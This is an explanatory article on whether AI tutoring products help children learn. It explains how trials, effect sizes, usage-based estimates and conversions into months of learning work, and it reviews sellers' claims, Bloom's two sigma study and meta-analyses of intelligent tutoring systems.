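# Claims that AI tutoring helps children learn, and the evidence behind them

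## The products and how a learning gain is measured

AI tutoring is instruction by software that reacts to what an individual child does or says. The software may be a math program that catches a wrong step, a cartoon rabbit that replies to a spoken guess, or a chatbot that helps with an essay. Schools were buying such programs decades before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and families now also find them in apps, television shows and toys. Sellers commonly promise that a child will learn more. Checking that promise takes some care because children learn a good deal without the software, and scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with learning.

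### Four kinds of product

The oldest kind is the intelligent tutoring system, software that tracks what a pupil knows and gives pre-written hints and feedback at each step of a problem. A well-known example is MATHia, which its maker, Carnegie Learning, describes as one-to-one online math coaching for grades 6 to 12, or roughly ages 11 to 18. On its product page, *MATHia*, the company promises that the program adjusts to every action a pupil takes. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, reported in *MATHia digital learning platform supporting core and supplemental instruction* (2021) that more than 500,000 middle and high school students used the program.

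Carnegie Learning reasonably markets MATHia as AI, but the label can confuse readers of the research. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) exclude such systems from their Stanford review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, describing them as often rule-based or probabilistic. A summary of "the evidence on AI in schools" may therefore include or omit several decades of trials, depending on whether its authors count these systems as AI.

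A conversational agent is software that holds a spoken or typed exchange. In a scripted agent, writers prepare the lines and the software chooses among them based on what the child says. *Elinor Wonders Why*, a science cartoon about a curious rabbit, has a scripted interactive version. PBS, the US public broadcaster, aims the show at ages 3 to 5, according to its *About Elinor Wonders Why*. Ying Xu, one of the researchers behind the interactive version, explains in The Conversation's *Kids' cartoon characters that use AI to customize responses help children learn* that Elinor asks the viewer a question, the software picks up the answer, and Elinor responds with fitting feedback or another clue. One episode is about the thickness of liquids. The interactive version is closer to a research project than to a released product. Tech Brew's *How PBS is using AI to help kids learn* (2024) reported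 that National Science Foundation grants were paying for tests of such episodes with two universities.

A chatbot tutor runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, and writes a new reply to each message. The one most parents will have heard of is Khanmigo, from the education nonprofit Khan Academy. According to Khan Academy's *Khanmigo is your always-available teaching assistant*, it is for elementary school through college and guides learners towards an answer instead of just supplying one. Children under 18 can use it only through a parent's account or their school district, and Khan Academy warns that its replies may contain errors, even in math.

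An AI toy is a doll, plush animal or robot that talks with a child through a language model. The Toy Insider's *This AI Robot IS Both Teacher and Companion* lists the Miko 3 robot for ages 5 and up. The robot recognizes faces and voices, chats, and comes with games meant to teach science and math. Miko advertises that a smaller robot, the Mini+, improves literacy and creativity and supports emotional well-being. Learning is one of several promised benefits, and a test of reading or arithmetic would not measure the others.

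These categories overlap, since a chatbot tutor and an AI toy both hold conversations. For anyone running a trial, the important difference is whether the replies come from a script or a language model. Researchers can check every line of a script before a child hears it, and the script will stay the same after the trial. With a language model, two children in one classroom may get quite different teaching, and the company can replace the model soon after the results come out.

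### Compared with what?

A pupil who spends a year with a math tutor will nearly always know more math at the end, but that pupil has also spent the year attending lessons, doing homework and growing older. A study that only tests one group before and after cannot separate the product's effect from everything else that happened between the tests. The What Works Clearinghouse (2022), the US Department of Education's service for judging education research, will not review studies with this design.

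A comparison group lets researchers estimate how much pupils would have learned without the product, provided that its members resemble the pupils who got it, which they often don't. If teachers volunteer to try a new tutor, for example, the classes that use it may have more enthusiastic teachers. In a randomized trial, researchers assign pupils, classes or whole schools to the product or to the comparison group by chance. On average, the groups then start out alike in motivation, family income and even traits that nobody measured, so researchers can attribute a later difference in scores to the product.

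Even in a randomized trial, pupils move away or miss the final test, and if one group loses more of its struggling pupils, the groups are no longer alike. Under the Clearinghouse's cautious rule, a trial that loses 20 percent of its pupils counts as sound only if the two groups' loss rates differ by no more than 5.4 percentage points. A trial with only one school in each group fails outright, however many pupils it has, because any other difference between the two schools could explain the result. The result also depends on what the comparison pupils were doing, because it is easier for a tutor to improve on an empty half hour than on half an hour of ordinary practice problems.

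Few studies of the newer products meet these requirements. Fesler and colleagues found strong causal evidence in 20 of the more than 800 papers collected by October 2025.

Companies do have plenty of data on how much each child used the product. In a 2021 press release, Carnegie Learning announced that MATHia "leads to better performance in algebra", citing a study that linked pupils' results to the number of units they had completed in the program. But stronger pupils get through more units in the same time. They may also attend more regularly or have a quiet place to work, and either would raise their scores even without the software. Adjusting for earlier test scores removes some of the effect of these differences, but it can't remove the effect of differences that nobody recorded, so a comparison of heavy and light users is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

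### From a gap in scores to an effect size

Tests come with different scales, so two points on one may mean much more than two points on another. Researchers get around this by dividing the gap between the groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread around the average:

$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\text{average with the product} - \text{average of the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

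Suppose the pupils with a tutor average 62, the comparison pupils average 60, and the standard deviation is 10. The effect size is (62 − 60) / 10 = 0.2.

If scores follow the usual bell curve, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 58th. A pupil at the 90th percentile would rise only to about the 93rd, because fewer pupils are left to overtake. Sellers often restate an effect size as extra months of learning, which requires further assumptions.

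The statistics chapter *How big a sample do I need?* notes that even effective educational programs seldom have effects above 0.3 or 0.4, so an effect of 0.2 is not as slight as it may look. Effects much larger than 0.4 are a reason to look at how the researchers got them.

An effect size depends partly on which standard deviation a study divides by. Some studies use the standard deviation of pupils' gains from first test to last, which is usually smaller than that of their scores. If the scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 and the two tests correlate at 0.8, the standard deviation of the gains is about 6.3. A two-point advantage is then an effect of 0.32 instead of 0.2. The What Works Clearinghouse converts such effects to the scale based on scores before using them, or discards them if the study omits the correlation. A trial restricted to pupils of similar ability can also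 produce a larger effect size, because their scores vary less.

In a small trial, even a large effect may not be statistically significant. The Clearinghouse's handbook gives an invented example of a reading trial with 80 pupils and group averages of 59.12 and 54.34. The effect size is 0.40, which is large by the standards of education, but the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) is 0.22, so the result misses the conventional threshold for significance. By the same arithmetic, a trial would need around 400 pupils for a true effect of 0.2 to be even twice its standard error. Adjusting for earlier scores reduces the number of pupils needed, while assigning whole classes usually increases it because classmates tend to resemble one another.

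### Pupils with access and pupils who use it

Many children who are given an AI tutor hardly use it. A study can report the average learning gain for all children with access or focus on those who used the tutor, and the two figures can differ greatly.

Take the averages of 62 and 60 again. Suppose that only 40 of every 100 pupils with access ever used the tutor, and that these 40 were somewhat stronger from the start. Without the tutor they would have averaged 63, and the remaining 60 pupils 58, which makes 60 overall, exactly like the comparison group. Now let the tutor add 5 points for each user. Users average 68, non-users stay at 58, and the group as a whole averages 62. An analyst could report any of the following:

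| Comparison | Gap in points | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Users against non-users with the same access | 68 − 58 = 10 | 1.0 |
| Users against the whole comparison group | 68 − 60 = 8 | 0.8 |
| Users against their own likely score without the tutor | 68 − 63 = 5 | 0.5 |
| Everyone with access against the comparison group | 62 − 60 = 2 | 0.2 |

The 1.0 and the 0.8 include both the tutor's effect and the head start that users already had. The 0.2 is the average difference for everyone who got the product, whether or not they used it. This is called the effect of assignment, or the intention-to-treat effect. A school deciding whether to buy licenses should mostly care about this number, since it will pay for the non-users too.

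The 0.5 is also a real effect, and a parent whose child will certainly use the tutor might reasonably prefer that figure. Nobody can observe the 63 directly, because no one knows which comparison pupils would have used the tutor. Researchers instead divide the effect of assignment by the share of assigned pupils who used the product, which gives 2 / 0.4 = 5 points. This calculation is valid if comparison pupils had no access to the tutor and if being assigned it has no effect on pupils who don't use it.

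It also depends on counting every user. The Clearinghouse accepts such estimates only when "user" means anyone who used any part of the program, since even a little use might help. If a company counts only the 20 heaviest of the 40 users as active, dividing 2 by 0.2 gives 10 points, twice the true effect, because the heavy users are credited with the other 20 users' gains. It is worth checking where the cutoff lies in claims about "active users" or "pupils who met the recommended usage".

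### Which test, and when

Studies measure learning gains with different kinds of tests. A standardized test, such as a state exam, covers a whole subject and is written by people with no stake in the product. Researchers and developers also write their own tests, often around the material the product teaches. The Clearinghouse rejects a test as "overaligned" when it gives one group an unfair advantage, for example by using vocabulary words that only the product's users had practiced.

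The choice of test also matters. Wolf and Harbatkin compared effect sizes across studies in the Clearinghouse's files. EdCentral puts the total at 373 studies with 1,553 effect sizes. Tests made by researchers or developers with a possible stake in the program showed larger effects on average than independent tests. Study quality did not appear to explain the gap, and the two kinds of test seemed to measure only partly the same thing.

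Some researcher-made tests are still worth using. No state exam tests four-year-olds on the thickness of liquids, and a broad test may contain only one question on a topic that a tutor covered for a month. A narrow test can show that children learned what the product taught, but it is much weaker evidence that they became better at science or reading.

The timing of the test also affects the measured gain. The World Bank's *Is AI making us smarter or just making us look smart?* illustrates this with a class that averages 90 percent on the day of the lesson and 60 percent a week later. An immediate test would record only the first score, while a delayed test, given days or months after the teaching ends, measures what pupils have retained.

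*Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) defines learning as retention and transfer, both of which pupils must manage independently. Transfer means using something learned in one setting to solve a new problem or in a different setting. For example, a pupil who has practiced equations on a screen shows transfer by setting up the right equation for an unfamiliar word problem on paper. Repeating the practiced problems with new numbers would be much weaker evidence. The paper distinguishes learning from performance, which is what someone can do at the time with whatever support is available.

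That last distinction matters more for chatbots than it did for older software. A hint from an intelligent tutoring system still leaves the pupil with a step to do, whereas a general chatbot can write the whole essay. If pupils keep the chatbot during the final test, their scores partly measure the chatbot. The blog post *The Wrong Test* (2026) points to a count in a widely cited meta-analysis of ChatGPT experiments with school and university students. Of the 51 studies behind its estimate for academic performance, nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, 33 did not report whether they could, and only nine clearly prohibited it.

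## What sellers claim and where the claims come from

Parents and school boards usually learn about a trial result from a blog post or press release, which restates the effect size in a phrase that is easier to picture. These phrases fall into a few types, and each type needs a different kind of evidence.

### What the advertising promises

The most concrete claims state how much students gained. Edmentum, which sells digital lessons to schools, issued the press release *Middle School Students Gained Over Half a Year of Extra Learning* on June 18, 2026. The company ran the study itself, with a third party validating it, and compared middle schoolers who had access to two of its programs with peers who used one or neither. Anyone with the scores could check such a claim, because it began as a measured difference on a state test. Converting that difference into learning time is the step that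 needs the most care.

Other sellers compare their software with a human tutor. Eedi, a British math platform, announced the results of a 2025 trial with Google in which pupils immediately fixed a mistake 93.0 percent of the time with a "human-AI team" and 91.2 percent of the time with a human tutor alone. The phrase "human-AI team" is accurate, but its significance is easy to miss. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) explains that an expert tutor vetted the AI's draft messages before pupils saw them, so the figures are little evidence of how a child would do alone with the AI. They also measure performance with help at hand, which may or may not last. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, makes a looser comparison in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, a 2026 blog post. He writes that Khanmigo "behaved like a human tutor" for students who engaged with it. He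 means that it probed their reasoning and pushed back on faulty logic, which a chatbot could do and still teach less than a person would.

In the same post, Khan calls Khan Academy a "proven learning platform". He means the exercises and lessons, which are older than the chatbot, and he concedes that the first version of Khanmigo did not change learning as much as many people had hoped. A hurried reader could easily mistake evidence for the exercises and lessons for evidence that Khanmigo works. Accelerate, a nonprofit that pays for independent evaluations of school software, warns about this mistake in *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026). It cites an observation by EdReports, which reviews teaching materials, that evidence for an established product rarely carries over to recently added AI features.

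"Research-based" can be an even weaker claim. Sawyer Altman runs Goblins, a math program in which a talking avatar helps pupils as they write on a virtual whiteboard. In *What Makes Goblins' Pedagogy So Effective?*, he cites studies of feedback, working memory and visual explanation going back to 1970. These studies are about teaching in general and are a good reason to design a tutor in a certain way. But a tutor can follow every principle they support and still fail because pupils find it dull or it misreads their written work.

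The broadest claims are about a child's development. Altman promises "a key future-ready skill", by which he means using resources to take ownership of one's learning. In *AI Tutoring Beats Active Learning in New Harvard Study*, an April 9 post on the blog of the children's reading app Bookbot, Sengupta (2026) asserts that AI tools which make children work step by step "actually strengthen thinking skills". Neither cites a test of the claimed skill. Miko's promise of creativity is another such claim, and US senators have sent a letter about toy advertising of this kind. To test such a claim, researchers would first have to define the skill and find a way to measure it.

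### Bloom's two sigma

Many of these promises rest on a bigger one, that software can give every child a personal tutor. The scientific source usually cited for it is *The 2 Sigma Problem*, a 1984 paper by Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago. Two sigma means two standard deviations, an effect size of 2.0, which puts the average tutored pupil ahead of about 98 percent of pupils in an ordinary class. Khan used Bloom's result in a 2023 TED talk that promised every student on the planet an AI tutor. Researchers still start from it too. *Generative AI in High School Programming* (2025), a Taiwanese study of a ChatGPT assistant for pupils learning C++, names Bloom's problem as its inspiration.

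The experiments were small and lasted about three weeks. Two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, randomly assigned pupils in grades 4, 5 and 8 to study probability or cartography in one of three ways. Some pupils sat in an ordinary class of around 30 and took tests for marks. Others sat in a class of the same size that used mastery learning, in which pupils got feedback after each test, corrected what they had misunderstood and took a parallel test. The rest were tutored alone or in groups of two or three, with the same cycle of tests and corrections. The mastery class finished about 1.0 standard deviation above the ordinary class, and the tutored pupils finished about 2.0 above it.

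So roughly half of the famous effect appeared in a full-sized class with no tutor. Other features of the experiments help explain why nobody has matched the 2.0 in normal schooling. The pupils studied one narrow, unfamiliar topic, and the final test covered only that topic. The ordinary class got no corrective work after its tests, while the other two groups got extra time for it. Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist who reviewed the tutoring research in 2011, pointed out that tutored pupils also had to score 90 percent on each unit test, compared with 80 percent in the mastery class. These choices are reasonable for finding out how much children can learn under excellent conditions, but they make the result a poor forecast of how much a year with a tutor, human or AI, will raise a child's score on a state math exam.

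Bloom thought that most societies could not afford a tutor for each child, so the "problem" in his title was to find methods of group teaching that worked as well as tutoring.

### What human tutoring achieves now

Modern reviews find a much smaller effect, though it is still large for education. Oreopoulos and Low put the average from randomized evaluations at roughly 0.3 standard deviations, citing a review that Philip Oreopoulos wrote with Andre Nickow and Vincent Quan. According to Orrerie, an unsigned online briefing, the review's estimate was 0.37 in the working paper and 0.29 in the published version, and no study in the review found an effect as large as two standard deviations. An effect of 0.3 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

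Individual programs can fall well short of that average. Youth Policy Lab's *Impacts of a Virtual Tutoring Model to Support Elementary Math Skills* (2026) reports that assigning pupils to Cignition, an online tutoring program, had a small positive effect that was not statistically significant. Only 27 percent of the assigned pupils received the intended 50 hours. At one site with just 31 pupils, nearly all of those assigned did, and the effect was 0.49. The tutored pupils also got less time with their own teachers, which may have offset some of the benefit.

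"As good as a human tutor" is a vague standard. It could mean an effect size of 2.0, if the reader has Bloom in mind, or 0.3, or an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

### Turning an effect size into months

To convert an effect size into months of learning, an analyst divides it by the amount that pupils typically gain in a month:

$$\text{months of learning} = \frac{\text{effect size}}{\text{typical gain per month}}$$

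The top number in the fraction comes from the trial, but the bottom number comes from elsewhere, often from different pupils, a different subject and a different country. Three recent results show how much the bottom number matters.

Chung, Zhang and colleagues, in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, report an effect of 0.15 standard deviations among high school students learning Python in Taipei, and equate it to as much as six to nine months of schooling. In a footnote, they assume that students gain 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year, the range for higher-performing school systems such as those of the US and Finland. Dividing 0.15 by those rates gives half to three quarters of a year. This was the more cautious of the two ranges they considered, since the World Bank's figure of 0.15 to 0.21 a year would have produced nine to twelve months. Both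 groups of students had the same chatbot, so the 0.15 measures the benefit of letting an algorithm choose the order of the practice problems.

The second result is for Goblins in an Arizona school district. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that middle schoolers who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used the program less or not at all. Accelerate, which commissioned the study, equated this to about three additional months of learning. That implies a gain of 0.037 standard deviations a month, about one and a half to two times the Taipei rate.

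The third and largest claim is from Sierra Leone, where Google tested a tutoring mode of its Gemini chatbot in junior secondary math classes for eight weeks. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) gives the effect of assignment as 0.258 and converts this to 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, benchmarked against low- and middle-income countries. The conversion fits the World Bank's range of 0.15 to 0.21 for a year's progress, since 0.258 divided by 0.21 is 1.2, and divided by 0.15 is 1.7. That range is equivalent to only 0.0125 to 0.0175 a month.

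Each of these conversions is correct on its own terms. Swapping the rates gives the following:

| Result | At Google's rate | At the Taipei rate | At Accelerate's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 0.258 | 15–21 months | 10–15 months | 7 months |
| Taipei, 0.15 | 9–12 months | 6–9 months | 4 months |
| Goblins, 0.11 | 6–9 months | 4–7 months | 3 months |

At Google's rate for converting effect sizes to months of learning, Goblins could have advertised a gain of six to nine months, the same as the Taipei study's headline figure. At Accelerate's rate, the Sierra Leone gain falls from well over a year to seven months. The published Sierra Leone gain is five to seven times the Goblins gain in months, but its effect size is 2.3 times as large.

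Some of the gap may come from different definitions of a year. The Taipei calculation uses twelve months, but a US school year has about nine months of teaching. If Accelerate's three months are school months, they are a third of a year's learning, and the implied annual rate is 0.33, not far above the top of the Taipei range.

*Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a blog review, notes that the World Bank's rate describes gains in literacy, and the underlying survey tested adults. Google applied it to fractions and exponents among young teenagers. The rate is also low because a year of school adds little in many of the countries concerned, and a low rate makes any given gain look like more time. This may be useful to a ministry that wants to compare a program with what its schools now achieve, but the same eight weeks would not necessarily put a child in Ohio a year ahead.

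Converting an effect size into months of learning depends on pupils' age at least as much as on their country. Accelerate's *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* (2026) reports an effect of 0.38 for LitLab, an app that scores young pupils as they read aloud, and equates it to two or three months of learning. That implies a rate of 0.13 to 0.19 a month, at least three times the rate for Goblins, because children in kindergarten to grade 2 improve so quickly at reading. LitLab has the largest effect size of the four but the smallest claimed gain in months. At Google's rate, the same effect would equal around two years. Accelerate says the result may be inflated because teachers volunteered and the study did not assign pupils at random.

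Claims stated in months of progress also tend to omit the margin of error. Google's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, which at the same rates converts to anything from under two months to more than three years. "Progress" may also include what children would have learned anyway. The New Zealand Ministry of Education's *Year 7–8 maths trial results* reports around two years' progress for pupils after 12 weeks of in-person small-group tutoring. This is the pupils' total progress, so it cannot be compared with figures for how much more pupils learned than a comparison group.

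Bloom reported an effect of 2.0 from three weeks of lessons on probability or maps. At the Taipei rate, that would equal seven to ten years of schooling, which is implausible as a gain in a child's general education. The conversion treats a gain on a narrow test as a gain across the subject, and this error is harder to notice when the effects are smaller.

### What changes on the way to the headline

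Sellers also choose which result to convert into familiar terms. Before the independent Goblins study came out, Goblins published its own analysis of the district's test data, reporting about three extra months of learning for pupils who solved one or two problems a week and more than six for those who solved ten. Altman later said the independent study showed a gain of 0.24 standard deviations from two problems a week, which he likened to the gap between a mediocre teacher and the best in the district. Barshay reports 0.11 for the same study. The two figures may come from different estimates in the paper, but Barshay also warns that the heavier users might simply have been more motivated, a caveat Altman leaves out.

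Khan made a similar choice about the Khanmigo trial by Oreopoulos and Low, but more openly. The effect of assignment was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he writes that he wants to "anchor on" 0.14, which he identifies as the implied effect of a full year of active participation. A district budgeting for all its pupils should expect about half that effect.

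Qualifiers can disappear even within one company. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* measures the 1.2 to 1.7 years against typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. Google DeepMind (2026), the company's AI laboratory, gave the same figure on June 9 but wrote only of "typical learning progress".

Sellers also cite research on one age group when promoting products for another. Bookbot is for children learning to read, but the headline of Sengupta's post is about 194 Harvard undergraduates studying physics. Over two weeks, each student took one lesson in an active classroom and another at home with an AI tutor built for the course. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, according to a test given straight afterwards. Sengupta acknowledges that the participants were not "five-year-olds learning to read", that the tutor was very unlike the apps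 most families download, and that nobody yet knows whether younger children would benefit in the same way. The post ends by inviting parents to try Bookbot.

With those caveats, the study supports only the conclusion that a carefully designed tutor can teach motivated adults a physics lesson well. It provides almost no evidence about an app that listens to a child sounding out words, because both the task and the learner are different. A parent who sees only the headline won't learn about these limits. The post also compares the Harvard gains to those from human tutoring, citing both Bloom and the review by Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, though their estimates of human tutoring's effect differ by a factor of more than five.

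### The sellers' best case

Most children who need human tutoring can't get it. Oreopoulos and Low note that intensive programs often cost several thousand dollars per pupil per year, and that districts trying to expand them struggle with staffing and scheduling. They put the cost of Khan Academy with Khanmigo at roughly $15. If human tutoring costs $3,000 and adds 0.3 standard deviations, each tenth of a standard deviation costs $1,000. At $15 for 0.07, the software costs about $21 per tenth, so it can be worth buying even if it helps less than a tutor.

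An AI tutor is also available when a human tutor isn't. LitLab is meant to fill the gap left by a first-grade teacher, who can listen to only one child read at a time. Goblins can talk with pupils in Spanish and six other languages, and few schools could find tutors for all of them. Khan also argues that school bans on AI are unfair because well-off families will always find tutoring for their children, and describes such a ban as "putting up a velvet rope disguised as caution tape". For many pupils, the realistic alternative to an AI tutor is a worksheet, or no help until the teacher is free.

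This is a strong argument for cheap help, and it doesn't depend on claims of two-sigma gains or extra years of learning. But $15 does not cover an adult to run the daily small-group sessions in which pupils used the software, which the district in the Khanmigo trial was already paying for. Nor can a school multiply a struggling child's gain by buying more licenses. The gains in that trial also resembled those that Oreopoulos and Low would expect from Khan Academy practice without AI, so the low price may be a better argument for practice software than for the chatbot that now comes with it.

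## Tutoring software before chatbots

In 1970 the computer scientist Jaime Carbonell described SCHOLAR, a program that could quiz a student on South American geography and answer some of the student's questions. Many researchers regard it as the first intelligent tutoring system, according to *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes* (Ma, Adesope and colleagues, 2014). Trials comparing such systems with other teaching became common from about 1997. These trials are the longest-running evidence on whether software can tutor children, and a company without trials of its own may be tempted to cite their results instead.

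### Following a pupil's steps

Before a 14-year-old uses tutoring software to solve 2(x + 3) = 14, the software's developers have divided the topic into small skills, such as multiplying out a bracket or subtracting a number from both sides. In the Cognitive Tutors, a family of programs that began at Carnegie Mellon University and led to MATHia, each skill is a rule with a condition and an action, such as "if a number stands in front of a bracket, multiply everything inside the bracket by it." The program can solve the problem with these rules, so it can recognize a correct step even when the pupil takes a different route, for example by first dividing both sides by 2 to get x + 3 = 7.

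Now suppose the pupil writes 2x + 3 = 14. The program tries to match each step to its rules, a process called model tracing, and no correct rule produces this one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, by Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, explains that the program also compares the pupil's work with known misconceptions. Forgetting to multiply the 3 is an obvious one to include, so the developers can prepare a message about it. The pupil then tries the step again. Some hints appear automatically when a pupil is struggling, and others only on request. The first hint might point to the bracket and the last might give the step away, and some pupils learn to exploit this.

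Simpler teaching programs wait for the student's final answer, mark it and offer another problem. Kurt VanLehn calls the choice of problems the outer loop and the help within a problem the inner loop. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, count a program as an intelligent tutoring system only if it helps students while they are working on a problem.

Some systems check a pupil's work against conditions that any correct solution must meet, and show a prepared message when the work breaks one. They do this without rules for solving the problem. AutoTutor, the older system most similar to today's chatbot tutors, holds a typed conversation. It measures how closely a student's explanation resembles prepared passages containing good answers or common mistakes, and uses the match to select a scripted hint or question.

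### Estimating what the pupil knows

A correct step is only a clue that a pupil has a skill, because pupils sometimes guess right and sometimes slip on things they know. Many systems deal with this through Bayesian knowledge tracing, which keeps a running probability for each skill. The calculation needs four numbers: the current probability *p* that the pupil has the skill, the chance *s* of slipping despite having it, the chance *g* of guessing right without it, and the chance *t* of learning it at each opportunity to practice. After a correct step, the program first revises its estimate and then allows for learning:

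$$p_{\text{correct}} = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)g}$$

$$p_{\text{next}} = p_{\text{correct}} + (1-p_{\text{correct}})\,t$$

Suppose the estimate is 0.4, the slip rate 0.1 and the guess rate 0.2. Of 100 pupils like this one, 40 have the skill, and 36 of them get the step right. The other 60 lack the skill, and 12 of them guess correctly. So 36 of the 48 correct answers come from pupils who have the skill, and a correct answer raises the estimate to 0.75. With a learning rate of 0.15, the program then adds 15 percent of the remaining 0.25, which brings the estimate to about 0.79.

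After a wrong step, the estimate would have fallen to about 0.08, because only 4 of the 52 wrong answers come from pupils with the skill. The allowance for learning would then have raised it to 0.22.

Programs often treat a skill as mastered at 0.95. With these numbers, a pupil just passes 0.95 after two correct steps, while a pupil who begins with an error needs three correct steps after it. The program can then choose a problem that exercises the skills the pupil most needs to practice. Once the pupil has mastered every skill in a section, the program opens the next one. This is a version of the mastery learning in Bloom's experiments.

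A company that reports how many skills its users have "mastered" may be reporting these estimates, which depend on the assumed rates as well as on the child's answers. If the guess rate were 0.5, as it might be for a two-option question, the same correct answer would raise the estimate from 0.4 to only 0.55 before the allowance for learning. The estimates are also based on steps the child took with hints available, so a high estimate is not evidence of transfer.

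### Why the reviews disagree

Several reviews have pooled the trials of these systems, and their average effects range from near zero to two thirds of a standard deviation. The most recent, *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (Leite, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), covers only US schools.

| Review | What it pooled | Comparison | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| VanLehn, 2011 | 54 comparisons from 28 studies | No tutoring | 0.58 |
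| Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2013 | 26 reports on school math | Mostly ordinary lessons | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| Ma and colleagues, 2014 | 107 comparisons with 14,321 learners of all ages | Any other teaching | 0.43 |
| Kulik and Fletcher, 2016 | 50 evaluations, 27 of them with college students or other adults | Conventional teaching | 0.66 (median) |
| Leite and colleagues, 2025 | 18 US school trials of 11 systems | Pupils without the system | 0.27 |

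Another review, published by Zhihong Xu and colleagues in 2019, looked at school pupils' reading comprehension. Leite and colleagues give its average as 0.60.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tests used. In Kulik and Fletcher's review, the average effect was 0.73 in the 38 evaluations that used only locally written tests and 0.13 in the nine that used only standardized tests. Among studies with the same kind of test, none of the other features they examined was significantly related to the effect. The same gap can appear within one study. In 1997 Koedinger, Anderson and colleagues reported on an early algebra tutor in Pittsburgh high schools. By Kulik and Fletcher's calculation, its effect was 0.99 on problem-solving tests written for the project and 0.36 on standardized tests. In the 2019 reading review, too, effects were about 0.73 higher on researchers' own tests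 than on standardized ones.

Kulik and Fletcher defend the local tests. They had already excluded evaluations whose tests reused questions from the software, and they argue that the algebra tutor taught pupils to solve problems, whereas multiple-choice exams mostly test whether pupils can recognize an answer. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't easily explain the result of a trial in Baltimore County, where the same teachers taught some classes with Cognitive Tutor Geometry and others with the usual course. Carnegie Learning itself judged that its course thoroughly covered 80 percent of the multiple-choice questions on the district exam, according to What Works Clearinghouse's *Cognitive Tutor* (2016). Pupils who used the software still did about eight percentile points worse.

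The measured effect also depends on the comparison group. VanLehn compared tutoring systems with no tutoring, which mostly meant students reading a text and solving problems without feedback. Ma and colleagues found an effect size of 0.42 compared with a teacher leading a large class, but no significant difference between the systems and human tutoring, whether one-to-one or in small groups. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, reviewing studies of college students, found effect sizes of 0.86 compared with no instruction, 0.37 compared with conventional teaching, and −0.25 compared with human tutors. A seller could therefore describe the same product as highly effective or as worse than a human tutor, depending on which figure it quoted.

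Longer trials have tended to find smaller effects. In Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's review of school math, the average effect was 0.52 for short studies, 0.06 for those lasting a semester and −0.02 for those lasting a year or more. Among the US trials, Leite and colleagues found an effect of 0.46 on tests right after the program ended and 0.16 on tests at the end of the school year. A short study often covers a single topic and tests it at once, perhaps with researchers in the room to fix problems, so its results may not apply to a course that lasts the whole school year.

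Including adults also raises some of the averages. In the studies Kulik and Fletcher pooled, the average effect was 0.44 for school pupils and 0.75 for older learners. The two largest effects, 1.97 and 3.18, came from a tutor that trained US Navy technicians.

Finally, reviewers have to decide how much weight to give each study. Kulik and Fletcher counted an evaluation of 24 people as heavily as one of 9,840. They worried that otherwise a few large evaluations of Cognitive Tutor, mostly with standardized tests, would dominate the result. When they gave larger studies more weight, the average effect fell to 0.50. Equal weighting makes sense for someone asking what tutoring software can do under good conditions. A district about to buy thousands of licenses should probably pay more attention to the large evaluations, and the average effect among those with more than 250 participants was 0.30.

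The 0.27 average for US schools is the most relevant one for parents and schools, since all 18 trials were randomized and none involved adults. But more than half of the 77 effects come from a single program, which teaches pupils to use a text's structure when they read. And only eight of the trials reported dropouts separately for each group, so nobody can apply the Clearinghouse's dropout rule to the other ten. The average on standardized tests was 0.20, about what the largest trial of these systems found in its better year.

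### The Cognitive Tutor trial

That trial tested Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a full-year course that combines software with textbooks. John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, published the results in 2014. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) describes the trial's design. It included 73 high schools and 74 middle schools across seven US states, with nearly 18,700 high school pupils and 6,800 middle school pupils. The researchers matched similar schools, then randomly assigned them to use the new course or keep their existing algebra course. Each school took part for two years, with a new group of pupils in the second. Teachers could therefore have two years of practice with the course, but pupils took it for only one year, except for a few who repeated algebra.

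Pupils were meant to spend two days a week on the software and three on group work and other classroom activities. Teachers got the four days of training included in the standard package. Pane told Education Week (2013) that the researchers gave schools "no special support", so the results should be a fair guide to what an ordinary customer would get. At the end of the year, pupils took a commercial algebra exam with 32 multiple-choice questions.

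In the first year, high school pupils using the course scored 0.06 standard deviations below the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second year, they scored 0.21 standard deviations above it, equivalent to a gain of about eight percentile points for an average pupil. According to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, the second-year estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant, possibly because the sample was smaller.

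Even the high school result is borderline. RAND reported it as significant, with a p-value of 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4 percent of the time. But testing results from two years gives chance two opportunities to produce a significant one, so the What Works Clearinghouse applied a stricter threshold, which the second-year result missed. In a new review dated May 2026, the Clearinghouse gave the trial its highest quality rating and again marked neither year's result as significant.

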